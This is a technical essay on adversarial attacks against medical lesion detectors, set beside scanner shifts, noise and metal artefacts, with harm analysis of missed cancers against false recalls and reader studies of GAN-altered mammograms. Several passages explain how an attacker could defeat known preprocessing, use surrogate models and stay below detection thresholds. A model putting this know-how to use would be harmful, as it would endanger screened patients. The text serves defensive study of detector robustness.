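Probabilistic robustness and a worst-case test can give opposite results for the same lesion. In the invented mammogram example, a computed change of about one grey level per pixel hid the mass by lowering its objectness logit by 2.34. If each pixel instead moved up or down by one grey level at random, and all pixels had equal influence, the logit would typically move by about 0.006. A drop of 2.34 would then be about 400 standard deviations from the average. The lesion would have a probabilistic robustness of practically 1 against this noise and would still fail the worst-case test.

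Blur and brightness changes do more harm than independent noise because they alter neighbouring pixels together. Zhang and colleagues tested two classifiers on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 small microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 labelled 90.68% of clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.74%. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar fall for another kind of classifier on microscope images of cells, from 73.30% on clean images to 44.83% on corrupted ones.

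These results concern classifiers, not detectors, and they do not give a clinic's error rate. The 40.20% accuracy applies only to images with motion blur. If one image in 200 were blurred this way, overall accuracy would fall by (90.68 − 40.20) / 200, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The study does not estimate how common each fault is, although the case for probabilistic robustness depends on those frequencies. A high R also gives no protection against someone who computes the perturbation.

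### Pitfalls in chest X-ray tests

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, including the work by Finlayson and Ma. Every paper used a single dataset, nine tested only one architecture, and only five considered an attacker without full access to the model. They also criticise the usual measure of success, because chest X-rays often show several diseases at once and radiologists disagree about them. Mistaking one disease for another also does less harm when both have the same treatment.

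The researchers then tested six DenseNet-121 classifiers themselves, trained on different collections of chest X-rays. They used PGD with 25 steps and an ε of 1/255, and counted how often each classifier's top-ranked finding matched the label. The most robust classifier, trained on the NIH collection, scored about 15%, and the least robust, trained on CheXpert, scored under 2%. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of a 100% success rate are far from true.

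However, their results do not show that a realistic attack would fail. The NIH classifier scored 13.78% under perturbations computed on itself and 15.66% to 15.81% under those computed on the other five models. Three of the six models scored slightly lower under perturbations from other models than under their own. Either the perturbations transferred almost perfectly, which would undermine the sceptics' case, or the scores were low for another reason. It is unclear which explanation is right because the tables give no scores for clean images.

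Another result suggests that the attack was too weak to measure robustness properly. When the researchers raised ε from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the top-ranked score rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so true worst-case accuracy cannot rise. The researchers suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

They also designed an attack around medical risk, which pushes the classifier towards diseases that rarely occur with the one it first predicted. This lowered the NIH classifier's score from 13.78% to 2.69%. They argue convincingly for stating who the attacker is and how much harm each error would do, but their more medically informed attack was the more damaging one.

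### What scanners, noise and metal do to lesion detectors

The best evidence for the sceptics is that detectors fail even when nobody attacks them. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, trained eight detectors on mammograms from Hologic scanners and tested them on images from other sources. The table shows the sensitivity of four one-stage detectors at 0.75 false boxes per image, on British screening images from four manufacturers' scanners.

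| Detector | Hologic | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOF | 0.938 | 0.908 | 0.701 | 0.683 |
| VFNet | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.777 | 0.652 |
| ATSS | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.678 | 0.629 |
| PAA | 0.929 | 0.917 | 0.251 | 0.338 |

YOLOF missed about 133 of the 419 masses in the Philips images. At its Hologic sensitivity, it would have missed about 26. The GE figures are less certain because they rest on only 85 masses. Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector in the study, fell from 0.902 to 0.386 on GE and 0.319 on Philips, so a two-stage design did not prevent the drop.

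Image intensity seems to explain much of the loss, though differences between patients could explain part of it. Garrucho and colleagues adjusted the brightness scale of every image to match the training set and retrained Deformable DETR, the transformer-based detector that had performed best. Its sensitivity rose from 0.771 to 0.934 on GE images and from 0.804 to 0.896 on Philips images. Sensitivity did not improve for images from BCDR, a Portuguese collection with younger patients and many more small and benign masses.

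A clinic that changed its scanner might lose more or less sensitivity than the study found, because the study measured sensitivity at the same false-box rate on each scanner, which amounts to choosing a new threshold each time. A clinic that kept its old threshold could miss more masses, or find more of them but also get more false boxes.

A hypothetical example shows how much the frequency of a failure matters. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 800 of whom have cancer, and examines a tenth of them on a scanner that lowers sensitivity as much as Philips scanners did for YOLOF. If sensitivity per woman fell as far as sensitivity per mass, the detector would miss about 20 more cancers. An attacker who hid every tumour but chose women at random would have to alter about 2,700 examinations to cause as many misses. An attacker who first ran a copy of the detector could choose the examinations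 with high-scoring boxes and would need to alter far fewer. Attack rates can also change with attackers' incentives, so past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

Highton and colleagues tested a RetinaNet that finds lung nodules on CT scans. Using a simulated scanner, they lowered the X-ray dose to add noise, placed a steel implant in the spine, or rotated part of the scan to imitate a patient who moved. They averaged the loss of mAP over several strengths of each fault. On 30 test scans with an initial mAP of 0.709, the average loss was 0.001 for noise, 0.228 for metal and at most 0.023 for movement.

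The loss from noise was tiny partly because the researchers' average weighted each noise level by how common it was in the data, so more than 80% of the weight fell on the mildest level they added. This weighting is right for ordinary scans, and the result contradicts the claim in *Lesion-Inspired Denoising Network* (2021) that even slight noise may make lesion detection unacceptable. The researchers did not weight the metal result by frequency. Small simulated implants produced streaks like those in a real scan from the collection, but larger ones produced streaks more extensive than any found there. Metal can lower this detector's mAP by about a third, but few patients would have a large implant next to a nodule.

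Tests on everyday photographs suggest that a detector's resistance to attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to natural corruption. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025), in *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*, found that larger YOLO models generally withstood FGSM and PGD better, but the smallest versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and several others lost less mAP to blur and pixelation, perhaps partly because their mAP was lower to begin with. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) reports that DETR was more accurate than a medium-sized YOLOv5 on clean photographs but generally less accurate on corrupted ones. On unfamiliar mammography scanners, however, DETR held up better than most other detectors tested. A screening programme would need to test detectors against the particular faults it expects.

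### Whether perturbations survive a change of model or image size

If the sceptics are right about the practical obstacles, a perturbation should lose most of its effect when the model or the image size changes. The benchmark by Winter and colleagues supports this for older attacks on everyday photographs, even when both models are versions of YOLOv3. They computed TOG's perturbations on one implementation and tested them on another. The vanishing attack cut mAP from 78.72% to 17.22% on the first implementation, but only from 75.84% to 66.87% on the second. TOG's untargeted attack, which does not aim for a particular error, cut mAP to 1.88% on the first and 59.47% on the second.

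Resizing had a similar effect on AFOG, an attack that learns which parts of the image to perturb most strongly. AFOG lowered the mAP of the transformer-based detector DETR from 80.3% on clean images to 13.23% when the images stayed at the size used for the attack. When Winter and colleagues resized the perturbed images to their original dimensions, mAP was 66.56%, so resizing removed about four-fifths of the damage. But Apostolidis and Papakostas found that resizing photographs to 640 by 640 pixels lowered the mAP of YOLO models even without an attack.

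OSFD, which distorts the features inside a network, transferred much better. The table shows the relative drop in mAP for three detectors that were not used to compute the perturbations. CAA computed its perturbations on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, and the other column headings give the single detector used.

| Target | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN |
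|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 87.5% | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DETR | 80.3% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| DINO | 89.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

An attacker with only YOLOv3 could therefore reduce the mAP of YOLOX, a newer one-stage detector with a different design, from 87.5% to about 14%. This is strong evidence against the general claim that an attacker needs the target model or a close copy. OSFD probably also worked despite some resizing, because these detectors normally use different image sizes, but the benchmark did not test that separately.

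DINO, a newer transformer-based detector, resisted the attacks much better. The paper's text gives DINO's largest loss as 27.3%, but the results table shows 40.2% for OSFD perturbations computed on Mask R-CNN. Both detectors had Swin transformer backbones in this benchmark, which may be why the perturbations transferred better between them.

DINO's resistance seems to depend on the attacker not having its weights. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues directly attacked a version of DINO that uses a Swin backbone, at an ε of about 8/255. On COCO photographs, their attack, AFOG, lowered the detector's mAP from 56.8% to 7.3%, and a variant designed to make detections vanish lowered it to 2.4%. A hospital with a transformer-based detector would gain some protection from outsiders but little from anyone with a copy of the model.

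Sceptics can still point out that OSFD is not designed to hide objects. When OSFD attacks built on YOLOv3 were tested on YOLOX, at least a third of the objects still had a well-placed, correctly labelled box, according to the benchmark's classification measure. Much of the fall in mAP may therefore come from extra false boxes, which a clinic would soon notice. TOG's vanishing attack, which is designed to hide objects, transferred badly. The benchmark shows that an outsider can badly disrupt a detector of everyday objects, but it does not show that an outsider can remove a single box without being noticed.

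OSFD took an average of 44 seconds per image on the benchmark's graphics card. At that speed, perturbing one woman's four mammograms would take about three minutes, and perturbing those of 1,000 women would take about two days. The attack is practical for stored files but far too slow for live colonoscopy.

### What would differ in a hospital

Several features of medical imaging would make it easier for a perturbation to survive than these photograph tests suggest. One is the shared pretrained weights that Finlayson and colleagues warned about. Garrucho and colleagues started all eight of their detectors from weights in MMDetection, an open-source toolbox, then trained them further on mammograms. An attacker could download the same weights, train them on a public collection and use the result as a surrogate. Finlayson and colleagues attacked chest X-ray classifiers through separately trained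 copies, which suggests that this could work. But TOG failed to transfer between two versions of YOLOv3, which suggests that a shared architecture alone may not be enough for a vanishing attack.

Fixed preprocessing also helps an attacker who knows what it is. The software of Garrucho and colleagues crops each mammogram to the breast and shrinks it to fit within 1,333 by 800 pixels. Shrinking by averaging is linear, so if S stands for this step,

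S(x + δ) = S(x) + S(δ).

Suppose the software shrinks an image by replacing each three-by-three block of pixels with its average. The attacker can compute a perturbation for the smaller image and copy each value to all nine pixels of the matching block. Averaging nine equal values gives the same value, so the network receives the perturbation intact, and no pixel changes by more than ε.

The AFOG test probably involved the opposite change. DETR usually enlarges photographs of this kind, so the attack would have altered an enlarged image, and shrinking it back to its original size would have averaged out fine detail. In mammography, the attacker would alter a large file that the detector then shrinks. The AFOG result is therefore a poor guide to mammography if the attacker knows the crop and the scale. If the crop were one pixel off in the example above, each average would combine two-thirds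 of one block with one-third of the next. Where neighbouring blocks had opposite signs, only a third of the intended change would remain. An attacker could therefore lose much of the effect by guessing the preprocessing wrongly, but could avoid this with a copy of the software.

Medical files with 12 or 16 bits per pixel can also store changes that an 8-bit file would round away. Small changes can survive even if the software later converts the image to 8 bits. A shift of 0.3 of an 8-bit level pushes about 30% of the pixels over a rounding boundary, and each of those pixels moves by a whole level, so the average shift is still about 0.3.

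CT illustrates how small these changes are. The nodule detector of Highton and colleagues uses intensities from −1,024 to 300 Hounsfield units, the density scale for CT, and clips anything outside that range. A perturbation of 1/255 is about 5 units, close to the most common noise level in the scans, a standard deviation of 4 units. A perturbation of 8/255 would be about 42 units. Clipping removes some of the attacker's options, because changes to bone well above 300 units never reach the network.

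Compression hinders an attack only if it discards information. Winter and colleagues note that JPEG compression can weaken perturbations but is not a complete defence. Hospitals often store diagnostic images with lossless compression, which restores every pixel exactly and so leaves a perturbation unchanged.

The sceptics' technical argument is therefore strongest when the attacker is an outsider who knows neither the model nor the preprocessing. It gives little reassurance about an insider with the software or a clinic that prepares the files itself. Their argument from frequency is stronger, because real lesion detectors have already performed worse in tests on images from unfamiliar scanners.

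### Experiments that would settle the matter

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train a YOLOv8 or RetinaNet lesion detector and give the attacker only a surrogate model built from public weights and images. The attacker would use the surrogate to compute a perturbation meant to hide lesions from the detector, then write it into the original 12- or 16-bit file. The file would pass through a working hospital archive and the detector's normal preprocessing. The researchers would then count how many lesions the attack hid and how many false boxes it added at the usual clinical threshold.

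Evaluators should run the same detector at the same threshold on images from an unfamiliar scanner and on scans with realistic noise. If perturbations transferred from another model hid fewer lesions than a change of scanner did, the sceptics would be largely right about attackers who don't have the model. If the perturbations hid most of the lesions, not having the model would no longer be a reason for confidence. Repeating the attack with the detector's real weights, and then with the wrong crop or scale, would show how much protection comes from keeping the weights and the preprocessing secret.

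Laboratory tests cannot show how often anyone would alter a scan to fool the detector. Hospitals could collect evidence by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, when the scanner produces an image and again when the detector receives it. Mismatches that staff could not trace to legitimate processing would give a count of altered files. The count would miss any images a clinic altered before computing the first hash.

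## Whether a missed lesion does more harm than a wrong label or a false alarm

When a mammogram looks suspicious, the screening clinic recalls the woman for more tests. (This is unrelated to recall meaning sensitivity.) A hidden lesion prevents a recall she needed, while a false box can cause an unnecessary one. The effect of a wrong label depends on how the clinic uses labels. No published study seems to have traced harm to patients from an adversarial attack, so the best evidence comes from cases where screening made the same errors for ordinary reasons. Nearly all of it concerns human readers and endoscopists.

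### What a missed cancer costs

In England, about 96 of every 100 women who attend breast screening get a letter telling them they need no further tests, according to the NHS leaflet on the programme. Women whose tumours the readers missed get the same letter and, like the others, are next invited three years later.

An interval cancer is one found between a normal screening result and the next screen. Public Health England's *Breast screening*, an information sheet for patients, reports about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women with a normal result. Most of these tumours grew after the screen or did not show up on the X-ray, and readers missed only a small number. An attack that hides lesions would add to the missed cancers, because the tumour would still be visible in the image but the detector would not mark it.

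Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, reviewed studies from many countries. Most programmes that screen every two years had 8.4 to 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, and radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms usually judged that 20% to 25% of these cancers had been missed. That is about 2 to 5 missed cancers per 10,000 screens. The share judged missed depends on how the radiologists review the mammograms. In one experiment, six radiologists classed 24% of the cases as missed when they did not know they were looking at interval cancers, and 42% when they also had the later mammogram showing the tumour.

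Missed cancers can take a long time to be found. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* reports that, of 235 missed cancers in a Spanish programme, 32% were found in the first year after the mammogram and 59% in the second. They tend to be large by then. A Dutch study in Houssami and Hunter's review gives an average size of 28.5 mm for missed cancers, compared with 24 mm for interval cancers that had not been visible before.

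The most alarming survival figures come from Wales, where 81.6% of women with screen-detected cancers were alive ten years after diagnosis, compared with 55% of those whose cancer the readers had missed. But another British study in the same review found no significant difference in survival between missed cancers and other interval cancers. Figures like these also exaggerate the harm of a miss, because survival is counted from the date of diagnosis. If a woman would die at 70 either way, a diagnosis at 62 instead of 65 increases her measured survival by three years without extending her life. Screening also picks up more slow-growing tumours, which have a better outlook whenever doctors find them.

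A Swedish study, *Screen-Detected Breast Cancer Outcomes by Mammography Participation in Immediate Past Screening* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to measuring the effect of hiding a tumour for one screening round. It followed 8,602 Stockholm women with screen-detected cancers, 1,482 of whom had skipped the previous round. Some of those 1,482 presumably had a tumour at that time that a mammogram would have shown. At diagnosis, 33.0% of the women who had skipped a round had a tumour of at least 20 mm, compared with 23.3% of those who had attended. After 20 years, 85.7% of the women who had skipped and 89.4% of those who had attended had not died of breast cancer. After adjustment for age, income and other background factors, skipping a round was associated with a 33% higher risk of dying of the disease (95% confidence interval 8% to 65%).

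When Mao and colleagues also adjusted for the size, spread and type of the tumours, the excess risk fell to 11% and was no longer statistically significant. The delay could still be harmful. It would kill by letting tumours grow and spread, so adjusting for size and spread removes much of the effect being measured. The same caution applies to *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review in which such adjustments reduced or removed the survival advantage of screen-detected cancers in some studies.

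The Swedish comparison probably understates the harm of a hidden tumour. Many women who skipped a round had no visible tumour at the time, and the study leaves out those whose tumours caused symptoms before the next round. But the women who skipped also had lower incomes and more alcohol-related disease, and statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for these differences.

It is less clear that a normal result harms people by reassuring them. In a study cited by Houssami and Hunter, Norwegian women with interval cancers had almost the same survival as women with breast cancer who had not yet been invited to screening (hazard ratio 0.98). It is also doubtful, according to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, that women with interval cancers put off seeing a doctor because of their last mammogram. A missed cancer therefore seems to leave a woman roughly where she would have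 been without screening, though she loses the benefit of an early diagnosis.

A missed bowel polyp can do more than delay a cancer diagnosis, because removing it might have prevented the cancer. *Post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer (PCCRC) rates vary considerably depending on the method* attributes most cancers that appear after a clear colonoscopy to lesions that the endoscopist missed or did not fully remove. *Missed colorectal cancer diagnosis by screening colonoscopy* (2025) examined 360 patients with colorectal cancer from a large American screening trial. Colonoscopy had found nothing in 62 of them (17%). The share was 31% for cancers in the proximal colon, the part furthest from where the endoscope enters. Some of these tumours may have grown after the examination.

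Most missed polyps are not significant. *Significant Missed Polyps in the UK Bowel Cancer Screening Programme (BCSP)* reports a miss rate of 30% for polyps in general, but a rate of only 1.6% for significant missed polyps. An attack that hid polyps at random would therefore mostly hide unimportant ones. The paper also cites an analysis of 314,872 colonoscopies that linked higher detection rates to fewer fatal cancers afterwards, so a lasting fall in detection would still be dangerous.

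### What false alarms cost

False alarms outnumber the cancers that screening finds. In 2023–24, English clinics referred 68,664 women for further checks and found cancer in 16,677 of them, according to NHS England (2025). About 52,000 women without cancer therefore had further tests, or 3.1 for every cancer found.

American clinics recall far more people. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) analysed almost three million screening examinations. It found that 9.0% of ordinary digital mammograms led to a false recall, as did 7.6% of examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. A woman had a 56% chance of at least one false recall over ten years of annual digital mammograms, and a 38% chance if she was screened every two years. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic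 screening* gives a European estimate of 20% over ten screens, two years apart.

A false recall usually ends with more imaging. In the American data, 1.2% of digital mammograms led to a recommendation for a biopsy in a woman without cancer, which is about 13% of the false recalls. If an attack caused 50 extra false recalls in such a programme, about seven women would be advised to have a needless biopsy. The others would face extra visits and tests, and many would be anxious while they waited. Readers who often see false boxes might also learn to ignore the detector's marks and miss cancers as a result.

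Another argument for taking missed lesions less seriously is that some would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis means detecting a real cancer that would have caused no symptoms in the person's lifetime. According to the NHS leaflet, it is the main risk of breast screening, because doctors cannot always tell which cancers are harmless and so offer treatment for them too. *Extending Age Ranges in Breast Cancer Screening in Four European Countries* models 1,000 women who have a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 69. It predicts about 9,000 examinations, 7 to 13 fewer breast cancer deaths, depending on the country, and 3 overdiagnosed cancers.

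A false box on healthy tissue does not itself cause overdiagnosis, because a biopsy there would find no cancer, but the extra tests might find a harmless tumour elsewhere. Hiding tumours would prevent some overdiagnosis. If screening finds 5.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, it finds about 49 in 9,000, and the model's 3 overdiagnosed cases are 6% of those. At that rate, an attack that hid 100 cancers at random would spare about six people unnecessary treatment and delay the diagnosis of the other 94. Some other methods estimate more overdiagnosis, but even at 20% the attack would delay 80 necessary diagnoses.

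### When a wrong label amounts to a miss

Radiologists who review interval cancers group detection and labelling errors together, whereas detector benchmarks separate them. Houssami and Hunter define a missed cancer as one that was visible on the earlier mammogram, but the reader either misinterpreted it or did not recall the woman for further tests. By this definition, a reader who mistook the tumour for something harmless made the same clinical error as one who never noticed it. In a British trial of screening in women in their forties, the signs that readers most often misinterpreted were granular calcium deposits (38%), asymmetric density (27%) and distorted tissue (22%).

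The outcome of a wrong label depends on how the software and the clinic use it. For example, an attack could change "malignant mass, 0.90" to "benign mass, 0.90" without moving the box.

| How the clinic uses the detector | What happens to the woman |
|---|---|
| The software hides benign findings from the reader | The tumour has no mark, as if the attack had deleted the box |
| The software shows every box with its label | The tumour is still marked, and a reader can disagree with the label |
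| The highest malignant score decides how urgently people read the examination | The examination moves down the queue or gets fewer readers |
| The detector alone recalls women with malignant boxes | No recall |

If a detector marks both benign and malignant masses and decides recalls by itself, it has to rely on the labels, or it would recall every woman with a harmless cyst. A wrong label is therefore most dangerous where no person reads the image. The equivalent danger in colonoscopy is that the detector labels a precancerous polyp as harmless, and the endoscopist trusts the label and leaves the polyp in place.

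Other wrong labels matter much less. If the detector labels a malignant mass as a malignant cluster of calcium deposits, the clinic still recalls the woman and can correct the error with further tests. If it labels a benign mass as malignant, it causes a false recall.

### Expected harm in 1,000 people

We can compare the two kinds of harm using a hypothetical programme that screens 1,000 people, 6 of whom have cancer. A detector alone decides whom to recall. It finds 90% of the cancers and wrongly recalls 5% of the 994 healthy people. One attack halves sensitivity by hiding lesions, and another doubles the rate of false recalls by adding false boxes.

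| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.4 | 0.6 | 49.7 |
| Hiding attack | 2.7 | 3.3 | 49.7 |
| False-box attack | 5.4 | 0.6 | 99.4 |

The hiding attack adds 2.7 missed cancers, and the false-box attack adds 49.7 false recalls. The hiding attack therefore does more harm than the false-box attack only if one missed cancer is worse than 18.4 false recalls (49.7 / 2.7).

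With other numbers, the break-even ratio is

R = Δf · (1 − π) / (Δs · π),

where π is the share of people with cancer, Δs is the loss of sensitivity under the hiding attack, and Δf is the rise in the share of healthy people that the false-box attack causes the detector to recall. The table gives R for different prevalences and strengths of attack.

| Cancers per 1,000 people | Hide half, or double false recalls | Hide all, or double false recalls | Hide half, or recall half of healthy people |
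|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 18 | 332 |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | 166 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 | 99 |

False boxes do more harm relative to missed lesions when the cancer is rarer, because there are fewer tumours to hide and slightly more healthy people to alarm. The strength of the attack matters as much as prevalence. At a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, if an attacker could make the detector recall half of all healthy people, the hiding attack would do more harm only if a missed cancer were worse than about 166 false recalls.

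The example assumes that the hiding attack leaves false recalls unchanged. A universal perturbation that suppresses boxes everywhere would probably remove some false ones too. If it halved both sensitivity and false recalls, about 25 fewer healthy people would be recalled, and the break-even ratio would rise from 18 to 28.

### How decision-curve analysis sets the exchange rate

The calculation cannot determine how many false recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Decision Curve Analysis* points out that accuracy measures such as the area under the ROC curve do not account for this. Decision-curve analysis includes it as an explicit input, in the form of the lowest risk of cancer at which further tests are worth having.

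Suppose the threshold is 5%, so that recall and no recall are equally good for a person with exactly that risk. Of 20 people with a 5% risk, one has cancer and 19 do not, so the benefit of finding one cancer must equal the harm of 19 false recalls. In general, a threshold of p implies that the benefit of finding one cancer is (1 − p)/p times the harm of one false recall. CRAN's *Decision Curve Analysis*, a software tutorial, applies the same reasoning to men deciding on a biopsy. If a man's threshold equals his predicted risk of 14%, the net benefit is the same whether he has the biopsy or refuses it.

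For a detector with sensitivity s that recalls a share f of healthy people, the net benefit per person is

s · π − f · (1 − π) · p / (1 − p).

The first part is the number of cancers found, and the second subtracts the false recalls, converted into cancers at the chosen exchange rate. Recalling nobody has a net benefit of zero. The next table gives the results for the invented programme, per 1,000 people.

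| Risk at which recall is worthwhile | False recalls per cancer | No attack | Hiding attack | False-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 4.39 | 1.69 | 3.37 |
| 5% | 19 | 2.78 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.12 | −2.82 | −5.64 |

At a threshold of 2%, hiding lesions does about 2.7 times as much harm as adding false boxes, but at 10% it does about half as much. The two attacks do equal harm at 5.15%, which corresponds to the ratio of 18.4. At 5%, either attack leaves the detector barely better than recalling nobody. At 10%, the detector is slightly worse than recalling nobody even without an attack, because it causes 9.2 false recalls for each cancer found, more than the 9 allowed at this threshold.

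A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people who weigh missed cancers and false recalls differently can each look at the threshold that reflects their view. The method treats every false recall as equally bad, whether it leads to one extra X-ray or a biopsy, and every cancer found as equally beneficial, including overdiagnosed ones.

### What real programmes already accept

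Screening programmes routinely weigh missed cancers against false recalls, and their figures give a rough idea of how many false recalls do as much harm as one missed cancer. If a hiding attack halves the number of cancers found and a false-box attack doubles false recalls, the break-even ratio is the number of false recalls that one missed cancer must equal in harm for the two attacks to be equally harmful. It is twice the number of false recalls per cancer found. The table gives this ratio for three real settings, assuming a detector that decides on its own whom to recall and performs as well as the present system.

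| Setting | False recalls per cancer found | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, AI-supported reading | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| England, 2023–24 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| United States, digital mammography | 22 | 43 |

The American row uses an earlier finding, cited by Ho and colleagues, that 4.4% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. The Swedish row comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and it marked suspicious findings for them. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 1.5% of healthy women had a false recall.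 There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply about 6.4 cancers found and 15 false recalls per 1,000 women in the AI group. The trial did not include adversarial attacks.

If a programme's recalls do more good than harm overall, the benefit of finding one cancer must outweigh the harm of the average number of false recalls per cancer found. In the United States, that means it must outweigh more than 22 false recalls. The true number should be higher still, because the least suspicious woman a clinic recalls has a lower risk than the average recalled woman. For the hiding attack to be worse in England, that woman's risk would need to be below about 14%, compared with an average of 24% for all recalls, and this seems very likely. In the United States, her risk would need to be below about 2.2%, compared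 with an average of 4.4%, which is plausible but less certain. BI-RADS, the American reporting standard for mammograms, sets the threshold for advising a biopsy at a risk of about 2%. This implies that up to 49 needless biopsies are acceptable for each cancer found, and a biopsy is worse than an ordinary recall.

The comparison is less one-sided when false recalls are counted per death instead of per missed cancer. In the Stockholm study, the survival gap between women who had skipped a round and women who had attended was 3.7 percentage points after 20 years. If hiding a cancer for one round causes 3.7 deaths per 100 cancers, the invented programme's 18.4 false recalls per missed cancer become about 500 per death, and England's 6.2 per missed cancer become about 170 per death. *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US* (2026) estimates that screening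 every two years from 40 to 74 prevents 6.8 deaths and causes 1,365 false recalls per 1,000 women, or about 200 false recalls per death prevented. In the four-country European model, the figure is between 12 and 46.

Anyone who considers the American strategy worthwhile must value a prevented death at 200 false recalls or more. By that standard, the hiding attack is worse at England's rates, but the comparison is undecided for the invented programme. The 3.7-point estimate is probably too low for tumours that were definitely visible, and a loss of 10 lives per 100 hidden cancers would bring the invented programme's figure down to about 180. Counting only deaths also leaves out the heavier treatment that a later diagnosis can require. On balance, the evidence therefore favours treating missed cancers as the greater harm when the attacks are of comparable strength, most clearly in programmes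 with few false recalls.

### One patient or a whole programme

Prevalence doesn't affect the calculation when an attacker picks a patient who is known to have cancer. In the invented programme, the detector had a 90% chance of finding her tumour, so hiding it adds 0.9 missed cancers on average. Placing a false box on a chosen healthy woman adds 0.95 false recalls on average. The break-even ratio is therefore about 1, and most people would consider a delayed cancer diagnosis worse than one needless recall.

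If the attacker picks a woman at random, she has a 0.6% chance of having cancer, so hiding her lesions adds an average of 0.0054 missed cancers. Adding a false box to a random woman's mammogram adds an average of 0.94 false recalls. Hiding lesions therefore does more expected harm than adding a false box only if a missed cancer is worse than about 175 false recalls. An attacker who uses a copy of the detector to find suspicious examinations is much closer to the case of the chosen patient.

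An attack on a whole screening programme could do far more harm. English clinics screened 2.15 million women in 2024–25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). If a single detector decided every recall and an attack halved the number of cancers it found, the programme would miss about 9,600 more cancers in a year.

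Staff would probably stop either attack within a year, but they would notice extra false recalls much sooner than missed cancers. At England's 2023–24 rates, clinics recall about 35 of every 1,000 women, give or take about 6 by chance. Doubling the false recalls would raise this number to 62, which is hard to overlook after only 1,000 women. Screening normally finds cancer in about 8.6 of every 1,000 women, give or take about 3, so a drop to 4.3 could easily be chance. After 10,000 women, screening would find about 43 cancers instead of 86, with a chance variation of about 9, and the drop would be as conspicuous as the rise in recalls after 1,000.

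By the time staff could notice each attack, the false-box attack would have caused about 27 needless recalls, and the hiding attack would have left 43 cancers undetected. The difference in detection time therefore matters more than the exchange rate. A national office that pooled results from all clinics could collect results for 10,000 women within days, while a single clinic might need months.

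Public Health England explains that the NHS also reviews earlier mammograms when a woman develops an interval cancer. A faint perturbation would leave the tumour visible to the reviewers, so they could recognise the miss, but possibly not until years after the attack.

A patient attacker could avoid a conspicuous drop in detections by hiding only one in 20 of the cancers that screening would otherwise find. After 100,000 women had been screened, this would also leave 43 cancers undetected, but the total found would fall only from about 860 to 817, and chance alone moves that total by about 29.

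## Whether the person reading the image would catch the error

A faint perturbation changes the detector's output but leaves the tumour in the image, where a radiologist can still see it. An attacker can also use a generative network to remove the tumour from the image or add a fake one, which can deceive the radiologist as well as the software.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They suggest that an expert may easily catch an attack that adds faint noise, because the software's wrong answer will not match what the expert sees. This assumes that the expert examines the image closely and trusts their own reading over the software's. Experiments with radiologists give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

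### When the attacker changes the lesion itself

Three studies have tested radiologists on images with generated alterations. The generator can redraw the tissue and has no perturbation budget ε, so these alterations are not small-perturbation attacks.

Zhou and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained one generator to remove cancerous tissue from mammograms and another to insert it. They attacked a classifier that labelled whole images, not a detector. On unaltered test images, it correctly classified 44 of 74 cancers and 319 of 364 negative images. After the alterations, it gave the opposite answer for 251 of the 363 images it had classified correctly (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 cancers.

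If a generator really removed a tumour, "negative" is the right answer for the altered image. The classifier also separated the altered images into their intended classes better than it had separated the real ones (AUC 0.94 versus 0.82). The generators may therefore have added patterns that made the images easier for the network to classify, whether or not a radiologist would use those patterns.

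Five breast radiologists judged whether images were real or altered. They first judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then trained by studying 100 real images beside their altered versions, and afterward judged 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised | After training | Real images recognised | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
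| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
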